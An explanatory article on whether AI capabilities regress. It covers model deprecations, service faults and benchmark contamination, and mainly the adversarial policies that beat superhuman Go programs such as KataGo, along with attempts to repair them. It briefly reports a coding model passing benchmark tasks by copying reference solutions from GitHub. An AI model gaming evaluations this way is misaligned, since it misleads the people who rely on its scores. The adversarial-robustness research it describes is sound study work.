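# Do AI capability gains ever reverse? Exploits, regressions and retired models

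## What would it mean for an AI capability to reverse?

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as play the board game Go, fix a bug in a computer program or transcribe speech. Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and usually chart progress as the best score to date. Such a chart cannot go down, whatever happens to the systems behind it. A capability reversal is a decline that the chart doesn't show. A company may withdraw a model or replace it with one that does some jobs worse, or people may discover that a celebrated system was weaker than they had believed.

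A popular form of the idea that AI only gets better is a rule from a book by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School: "Assume This Is the Worst AI You Will Ever Use." The blogger parmsam quotes it in *Worst AI Principle* as one of four rules from the book. Mollick means it as planning advice, so that people don't dismiss a use of AI because today's tool does it badly. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* reports that he expects AI to keep growing, either linearly or exponentially. The advice is reasonable, but as a description of how AI develops, the rule could mean several things, some of them false.

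### Capabilities depend on conditions

A claim about a capability is incomplete unless it specifies how much time and computing the system gets, which tools it may use and, in a game, who the opponent is. Published research often omits these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 studies that tested language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

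The choice of tasks matters too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested coding systems on 642 software repairs. A system built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of them and one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%. But on a subset of 51 hard repairs, the Gemini system solved 58.8% and the Claude system solved 88.2%.

A low score does not prove that an ability is missing. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers were prime. A reply to the study, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers, and the drop in accuracy disappeared. The model's default guess had changed, with the March version calling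 almost every number prime and the June version calling almost every number composite. In most cases neither version was checking for divisors, so both would have scored around half on an even mix of numbers.

A capability can be treated as a stable pattern of performance over many similar tasks under fixed conditions, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes. If the pattern gets worse under the same conditions, the capability has reversed. This is more workable than equating a capability with a single score, which would make every bad run count as a loss. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities roughly as latent properties that explain and predict success across tasks, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise separates having a competence from showing it. That distinction is sound, but pushed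 too far it makes a reversal impossible to establish, because someone can always suppose that a better prompt would bring the ability back.

### Weights, harness and service

What people call "a model" usually has three parts, and each can change without the others. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them. A stored file of weights does not wear out. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness as the software around the weights that controls what the model sees, how its actions run and when an attempt ends. The hosted service is everything the provider adds to sell access, including machines, serving software and default settings.

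OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records some changes to the service that left the model itself unchanged. In February the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. In March it fixed a small bug in the handling of images sent to GPT-5.4 and told customers that quality might improve, which implies that some of them had been getting worse results than the model could produce. The model behind a name can also change. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to newer snapshots in May, June and August, so a customer who used that name all summer was using several models.

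Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran the same harness with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On their 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a plain rerun. Some pairings of harness and model did show large effects. One harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, a deficit associated with answers being cut off at a length limit, but led a rival by 14 points with a different model. Anyone who reports a capability should therefore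 still name the harness, but many of the published gaps rest on single runs and may be partly noise, as may apparent losses of capability.

### Three strengths of the ratchet claim

A ratchet is a wheel that turns in one direction only. Someone who says that AI progress works like a ratchet may mean any of these:

- The record never falls.
- The best system that people can use never gets worse.
- Each new model is at least as good as the last one at everything.

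The claim about the record is true by definition. Give each system *i* a release date *r*ᵢ and a score *s*ᵢ, its best result on a fixed test within a fixed budget of time, computing and tools. The record frontier is the running maximum

R(t) = max { *s*ᵢ : *r*ᵢ ≤ t }

R(t) is the maximum over all systems released so far, so a new release can raise it but never lower it. It would stay level even if every later system were worse and the owner of the record-holding system had erased it. A rising record chart is therefore no evidence against reversals, and a forecaster who fits a line to it is using data that cannot show a decline.

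The claim about usable systems concerns a different quantity. Let U(t) be the set of systems that a given group can use at time t. The available frontier is

A(t) = max { *s*ᵢ : *i* ∈ U(t) }

Systems can leave U(t) as well as join it, so A(t) can fall, but only observation can show whether it does. The answer may differ between groups. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security testing, only to specialists it approved separately, and everyone else had to use the other available models. Gringras and Salahshoor use a measure similar to A(t) to calculate how far a study lags behind the frontier, which they define as the top-scoring model publicly available when the study's researchers ran their tests.

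Delivered performance, D(t), is what users of a service get, given its settings, instructions and faults. Noise aside, D(t) ≤ A(t) ≤ R(t). For many people D(t) is lower than A(t), and the gap can be wide. In August 2025 the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) passed on Mollick's observation that at high effort GPT-5 ranked top on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but at minimal effort it ranked below the older GPT-4.1. Users could get either effort level, sometimes within one conversation.

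OpenAI no longer claims that each new model is at least as good as the last at everything. In July 2023 it wrote that GPT-4 had improved on most metrics but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", a statement that Scientific American quoted.

### An invented example

Suppose the only AI developer releases five models, one a month starting in January, and they score 50, 58, 55, 63 and 61 on the same test. The developer's chat service always runs the newest release, without faults. Older models stay on sale, except that the developer withdraws the 63-point model in May and brings it back in June.

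| Month | Event | R(t) | A(t) | D(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Release scoring 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| February | Release scoring 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| March | Release scoring 55 | 58 | 58 | 55 |
| April | Release scoring 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| May | Release scoring 61; the 63-point model withdrawn | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| June | The 63-point model returns | 63 | 63 | 61 |

The record rises twice and never falls. The available frontier drops two points in May and then recovers. Delivered performance falls in March and again in May, and in June chat users still get performance two points below what a customer could get by choosing the April model by name.

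Much of this depends on when the developer withdraws old models. If it had withdrawn each one on the day it released the next, A(t) would have dropped to 55 in March. If the withdrawal had come in a month without a new release, A(t) would have dropped from 63 to 58.

The single score also hides changes on individual tasks. Say the test has 100 tasks. If the April model solved 15 that the February model failed, but failed 10 that the February model solved, it would score five points higher. Engineers call those 10 losses negative flips. R, A and D would all rise in April, even though some customers would find that the model could no longer do their particular job. The March fall of three points, meanwhile, might just be random variation. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points.

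### What can look like a reversal

Six kinds of event can make AI seem to have gone backwards. They differ in what people lose and how easily people can get it back.

| Event | What people lose | Can they get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds an exploit, a strategy that wins by triggering a specific blunder | Confidence in an ability that was never as solid as they thought | Developers can try to remove the weakness |
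| A new version trades one skill for another | The skill, in the newest version | Yes, while the old version is on offer; after that, by further training |
| A provider misconfigures its service | Delivered performance; the weights are intact | Yes, by fixing the fault |
| An owner withdraws or retires a model | Access | Yes, if the owner has kept the weights and is willing |
| The means of building a system disappear | The power to make the system again or repair it | Only by recreating the missing data, equipment or know-how |
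| People get better at the task | The system's lead over people | Only by improving the system |

Few of these cases involve the loss of the ability itself. A new version may really lack a skill that the old one had. If the means of building a system are lost, the ability remains available until the last working copy is lost too. When a service is faulty or a model is withdrawn, the ability is still in the weights, but people can't access it.

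The events can also compound one another. A customer who needs a skill that the new version lacks can keep using the old snapshot only until the provider retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* distinguishes deprecation, the company's term for the notice, from shutdown, when the model stops being accessible. It recommends a replacement for most models, but the replacement may not do what a given customer needs. Sometimes OpenAI names no replacement, as with its Sora 2 video models, which it scheduled for removal from its developer service on September 24, 2026. Whether such a removal lowers A(t) for the public depends on what rival companies are offering that day. If a model has open weights, meaning parameters published for anyone to download, anyone who has kept a copy and has the hardware can go on using it.

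### Slowdowns and corrected scores

A slowdown is not a reversal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score on that benchmark, a set of 500 software repairs, was still rising, though only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Some of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark, such as tests that reject correct answers, which better models can do little to overcome. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

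A score can also drop because an evaluator corrects it, with no change to the model. The same audit found contamination, which means that models had seen test problems or their solutions in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Removing those tasks could lower a model's score.

Dan and colleagues found a related fault while repairing the first version of SWE-Bench Pro. On 351 of the tasks it solved, a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because in a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only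 15 failures into passes. If GitHub were unblocked, the old score should largely return, and it would accurately measure how well the model repairs software when it can look up the answer.

Finding an exploit corrects a belief about what a system can do, as finding contamination or copying does. But an exploit is a fault in the system rather than in the measurement. The system fails at the task itself, within the rules, against an opponent who knows its weakness.

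### Average case, worst case and "superhuman"

Average-case performance is a system's mean score over the inputs that normally arise. Worst-case performance is its lowest score on any input that the rules permit, including inputs that an opponent chooses because they are hard for the system.

A system can perform almost perfectly on average and still fail completely in the worst case. A system that fails on one input in a million succeeds 99.9999% of the time in ordinary use, but an opponent who knows the failing input and can present it at will beats the system every time. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the fault, since a thousand random trials would have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. A rising average also does not guarantee any improvement in the worst case. The best-known example is in Go, where programs that outplay the strongest professionals lose to weak opponents who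 steer them into one particular mistake.

Whether such a program is "superhuman" depends on what the word means. Usually it means that the program beats the best professionals in ordinary games, which is a claim about the average case. It could also mean that no human could beat the program with any strategy, or that the program chooses at least as well as the best human in every position. An exploit that a person can carry out refutes the last two claims but not the first.

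The comparison also needs to specify which people are involved, how much time they have, and what help they get. Players can study a program's games and improve, or learn a trick that another computer found. The program may then lose its title even though its weights have not changed.

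## How do weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) quotes Lee calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". Later programs are even stronger, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the best of them, but loses to beginners. Understanding the attack requires knowing a few rules of Go and roughly how KataGo picks its moves.

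### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. NRICH's *Behind the Rules of Go* explains that a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so four enemy stones capture it. When two groups surround each other, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture.

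An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Most rules forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. An opponent can therefore fill a group's only eye as the final, capturing move, but can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because filling either one leaves the other open. Such a group is alive, and a group that can't avoid capture is dead. According to the British Go Association's *How to Play*, players don't have to finish capturing a dead group once both sides agree it is dead.

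A player with no useful move left may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer play requires rules that work without agreement, and many programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules. Under these rules, according to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that "reach[es] only" their colour. An empty area that touches stones of both colours scores for neither player.

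### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when the researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before a move is called the number of visits.

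To decide which position to examine next, the search walks down the tree from the current position. Wherever it is KataGo's turn, the walk follows the move *c* with the highest total of

V(*c*) + α · π(*c*) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(*c*))

V(*c*) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move *c*, π(*c*) is the probability that the policy gives the move, and α is a constant. S is the number of positions already in the tree from this point on, and S(*c*) is the number that follow *c*. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search instead favours the replies that look worst for KataGo. More visits make play stronger, but the network's output determines where most of them go. If the network rates a group as perfectly safe, the search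 will make few visits to moves that could rescue it.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves that the search chose and the value to match who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples. The KataGo network that the researchers mainly attacked had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, passes the best humans somewhere above 128 visits per move, and at 512 visits is more than 600 rating points ahead of the top-ranked person. These estimates rest on several indirect comparisons, so the exact crossing point is uncertain, but KataGo used thousands of visits per move in most of the attacks below.

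Self-play can correct KataGo's weaknesses only in positions that the two copies of the program reach. If KataGo had a blunder that was easy to trigger, its copy would trigger it and training would correct it. But nothing in self-play steers the copies toward positions that both misjudge in the same way, so those errors can survive training.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues set out to find such positions automatically. They froze KataGo, which they call the victim, so that it couldn't learn during the experiment. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play the victim repeatedly. The adversary started with random weights and had a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers compared with the victim's 40. It learned only from its own turns because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

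The main change was to the adversary's search. Whenever it is KataGo's turn, the search sends the position to KataGo's network and draws the reply from the policy the network returns. An ordinary search models an opponent who finds good replies, so it rates most traps as worthless. Because the adversary's search uses replies from KataGo's network, it rates traps that the network tends to miss by how well they work against KataGo.

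A network with random weights would lose every game to a superhuman program and learn little. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a harder opponent once it won more than half its games (later, three quarters). After it could beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

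The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access. A human opponent, who sees only the moves, has far less. The adversary's only moves in a game were placing stones and passing, the same as any other player's.

Training the adversary behind the headline results also took a lot of computing, equivalent to running a single V100 graphics processor for about 2,223 days, or roughly six years. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

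The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong humans, but weak humans beat the adversary. The researchers looked for this circle of results to rule out the possibility that the adversary, which had less training than KataGo, was simply a better Go player that had learned faster. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played two games against the strongest adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary also spent a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In all these games it modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

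### The pass exploit

The first adversary made KataGo stop playing too early. It secured one corner of the board and let KataGo take the rest, except for a few weak stones it left scattered inside KataGo's area. Then it passed, KataGo passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary got its corner, but the empty points in KataGo's much larger area counted for neither player because they touched the scattered stones.

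This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move in those games, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of about 134 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

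Many Go players objected that this was a scoring trick, because two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and KataGo would have won easily. In the discussion under *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several commenters argued that KataGo had learned to play by human rules and had then lost under different ones. One of the researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the current rules as input, and that none of the area-scoring rules it supports would have made it the winner of these games. The optional settings that make KataGo pass more readily, as a courtesy to human opponents, were off. KataGo's behaviour with search supports the reply, since it stops passing once it looks a few moves ahead under the same rules. A critic who had blamed mismatched rules withdrew the claim after checking.

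A better criticism in the same thread is that nobody relies on the network alone. The network suggests moves for the search to check, and the search catches this mistake almost at once. Wu could not get KataGo to pass in the published positions when it used even a tiny amount of search. The researchers won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, but only by running a copy of KataGo's search inside their own, and their win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits. So the pass exploit reveals a real error in the network, under rules that KataGo trained on, but it hardly matters for KataGo as people use it.

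This attack was also easy to block. The researchers wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has moves outside territory that is unconditionally its own. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned a much more serious attack.

### The cyclic exploit

The second adversary wins by capturing stones, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of scoring rules. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, surrounds the group from outside, and captures it.

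Kellin Pelrine, a team member who plays at 6 dan, an expert amateur grade, describes a typical game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in KataGo's part of the board that any strong player would have written off as dead. KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary used those "dead" stones as the inside of a trap. Over about the next hundred moves, it placed more stones around the outside of KataGo's surrounding group, which by then formed a closed loop.

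Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and the adversary eventually won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's win estimate usually stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game on the site, against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at 250, over 99% at 254, under 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and under 1% again at 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

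### Why a ring confuses the network

Wu attributes these losses to the network counting a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, and information about a distant part of a group has to travel through many layers. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains the attack to Go players, Wu compares this to a game of telephone in which each stone receives a running total of the liberties on one side of it, adds its own and passes the total on.

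This method gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because every total ends at the tip of a branch. A ring has no tip, so a total can go round it more than once. If a ring has six liberties, going round twice gives twelve, and the group looks safe in a race that it would lose with six. Avoiding the error would take a more complicated method that keeps track of which stones it has already counted.

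Self-play gave the network little reason to learn such a method. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

Decent evidence supports the general idea. Wu reports that the misjudgement disappears in many positions if one edits the board to break the ring while keeping the group surrounded. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison inside the network, using pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two but had the same best moves and nearly the same score. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently depending on whether the ring was complete. This shows where the network's response differs but doesn't prove the double counting, and Wu put his confidence in the broad account at only a little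 over 70%.

### How often the exploit works

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches, against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the last row, KataGo examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions as its opponent and still lost more often than it won. Because they played only 50 games, KataGo's true loss rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so nobody plays this way in practice.

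Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability: how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it could do against perfect play. If two players share the colours equally, perfect play guarantees each of them half the wins, so

exploitability = (highest win rate any opponent can reach) − 50%

Go is too large for anyone to calculate the highest win rate an opponent could achieve against a program, but the win rate of any known opponent gives a lower bound. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

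More search helps. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had adapted to stronger victims during training. In a sample of the adversary's wins, KataGo made the decisive mistake about 6 moves before the capture when it had little search, and about 8 moves before when it had 10 million visits. The longer gap makes the capture harder to foresee. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

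The exploit needs a board of at least 12 by 12. On smaller boards, the adversary does not manage to build the ring, and it does not win.

### Other Go programs

To check whether the weakness was an accident of KataGo's training, the researchers took the adversary trained only on KataGo and played it against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

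Those rates sound like failures, but a novice should win essentially no games against such programs. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In the Elo system, which Go and chess players use for ratings, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A 3.5% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of roughly 580 Elo points. Replying for the team under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary loses to novices, so general strength can't explain its wins, which came from capturing rings. Five wins are enough to show that ELF OpenGo has the flaw, but too few to estimate the win rate precisely (it could be anywhere from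 1% to 8%).

The low rates are partly due to the test setup, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies and so was repeatedly wrong about its actual opponent's next move. Wu manually ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He expected that an adversary trained against any one of them would consistently beat that program.

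Getting better at ordinary Go may have made KataGo easier to beat in one respect. The adversary that beat the strongest network did poorly against a very early, much weaker one. At the start of its training, when it was using other tricks, the adversary had often beaten that early network. Pelrine suspects that the early network survived the later attack by accident, because it plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them save the group. A stronger player makes more valuable moves instead.

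### Kellin Pelrine's games

The adversary's strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Pelrine studied records of its games and then played without computer help. His best-documented opponent was JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest program on the server at the time. *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's standard conditions for human play. In the one loss, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

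Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of 3, 5 and then 9 stones, placed on the board before play began. With nine extra stones, a top human player would win practically every game against any person or machine. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the method against the strong programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

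Pelrine is weak only compared with these programs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* likens his level to an international master's in chess, well above a casual player and below the leading professionals, and warns that most readers probably couldn't repeat his wins. A commenter there questioned whether a person had really beaten KataGo, since a computer had found the strategy at great expense. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time and nobody credits the computer with the win. That seems right here, because KataGo's opponents now include people who know about rings.

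### What changed, and what didn't

KataGo did not get worse at Go. The network that lost to the adversary had the same weights as before, and it would have done just as well against a professional who didn't know about the exploit. The experiments showed that people had overestimated its worst-case performance.

A commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* relayed a complaint from a specialist in multi-agent systems that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players, and that textbooks say so. The researchers replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. That expectation was reasonable, because an idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that rock-paper-scissors patterns fade in games like Go as the players get stronger.

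The correction also had practical consequences. JBXKata005 began losing to Pelrine without any change to its software. An average over "ordinary" games is an average over the opponents who turn up, and a published exploit changes how they play. (KataGo's developers have been training it on ring positions since December 2022, with partial success.)

The exploit is narrow, and nothing in the experiments suggests that KataGo plays normal positions worse than people had thought. If large rings appear in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, losing every one of those games would lower its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Professionals can therefore go on using it as a training partner.

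But 0.1% is how often rings arise when nobody is trying to make one. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one it had still made a ring or a ring with one stone missing. The exploit is also more general than a memorised sequence of moves, since Pelrine could carry it out against different programs and from a very unfavourable starting position. Counting liberties is one of the first things a human player learns, and the exploit shows that KataGo had not learned to do it in a way that works for every shape. Someone using KataGo to analyse a game with a ring in it may get a confident and completely wrong evaluation, even if neither player has heard of the exploit.

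KataGo has other weaknesses besides the ring. The patch against the pass exploit created a new one, because passing is the only good move in some positions and an adversary learned to set them up. *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes a "gift attack" against a later KataGo that had trained on rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it works less well at higher visit counts. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited passing or rings, so its record of good results was weak evidence that no such exploit existed.

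## Have the Go programs been repaired, and are they still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would fix, or it might have so many that someone could always train a new adversary to find another. One commenter assumed the first and welcomed the discovery of a weakness that developers could now remove.

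In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could remove the weakness. The team, which included several of the people who had found the ring exploit, examined three ways of protecting a Go program and trained new adversaries against each protected version. The adversaries beat every version, mostly by capturing rings again.

The researchers had reasons to hope for better results. Go programs already play far above human level, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go is a zero-sum game, so in principle a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. The team also knew exactly which attack to defend against, and people can teach a novice to stop it.

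### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers began the first repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that already contain a ring. They have since raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. In these games, both copies of KataGo have to play the ring out, and training corrects the network when it misjudges who will capture whom.

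The defence worked against the original adversary. Playing without search, KataGo's May 2023 network beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions. But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against the repaired KataGo, its win rate rose from 0% to as much as 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computing as the defence, and the adversary's strategy barely changed.

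Tseng and colleagues measured how well several such attacks worked as KataGo searched more. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it was developed from, with KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
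| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The researchers trained a different adversary for each network, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't mean that KataGo's defence was deteriorating. All of these rates are below the 97% that the original adversary achieved against the unrepaired network. FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind the research, also notes in *Beyond the Board* that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo. The repair therefore helped, but it didn't remove the fault, because the program still loses 56% of its games to a novice-level opponent while examining 65,536 positions per move.

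The gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake. Most rule sets include a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead now survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks which moves superko forbids.

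David Wu, KataGo's developer, found that the network's raw output in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. He guesses that the same shape is harmless in most real games, where the stones are played in a different order, so the network learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and search finds it more easily than it finds a doomed ring.

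In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the December 2023 ring attack to KataGo's training. The network released three months later lost to the larger ring in the last two rows of the table.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu uses. The rest were ordinary self-play, which kept up its general skill.

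Given at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, probably because its training data still contained games from all the previous rounds. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had instead predicted that such a contest would repeat itself. KataGo would learn to defend against rings in the top left corner, the adversary would move to the top right, and by the time KataGo had adapted, it would have forgotten about the top left.

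Yet the ninth KataGo was still beatable. The last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, after using 26% as much computing as the whole defence. It won with another ring, this one around an unusually small group. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary, starting from an early version that had never learned the ring attack. It had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo but still learned a ring attack. With less than 5% of the defence's computing, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, though more search cut that to 4% at 4,096 visits.

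The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When the ninth version played the 2022 network it had started from, with 4,096 visits each, the old network won 66% of the games, a difference of about 115 Elo points by the usual rating formula. The researchers had been willing to give up some strength for security. This is a clear case of a capability reversing, since an attempted repair made the newer version weaker than its predecessor at the main task. The old network still exists, so nobody lost access to the stronger player.

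### Replacing the network's design

Wu had suspected that KataGo makes mistakes with rings partly because its convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer. Wu said in 2023 that he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

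Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, entirely on its own self-play games. Training used 563 days of V100 processor time, compared with 41,511 for KataGo's May 2024 network. The transformer was weaker than a convolutional network that used the same amount of computation per move. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

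The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, far more than such a poor player should win. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training alone took about 409 V100 days, a considerable amount relative to the little compute used to train the transformer itself.

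Convolutions therefore can't be the whole explanation. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had blamed them conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. The other half of Wu's account still fits the result. He argued that large rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn about them, and the transformer learned from self-play too. The researchers also name self-play as a likely cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better.

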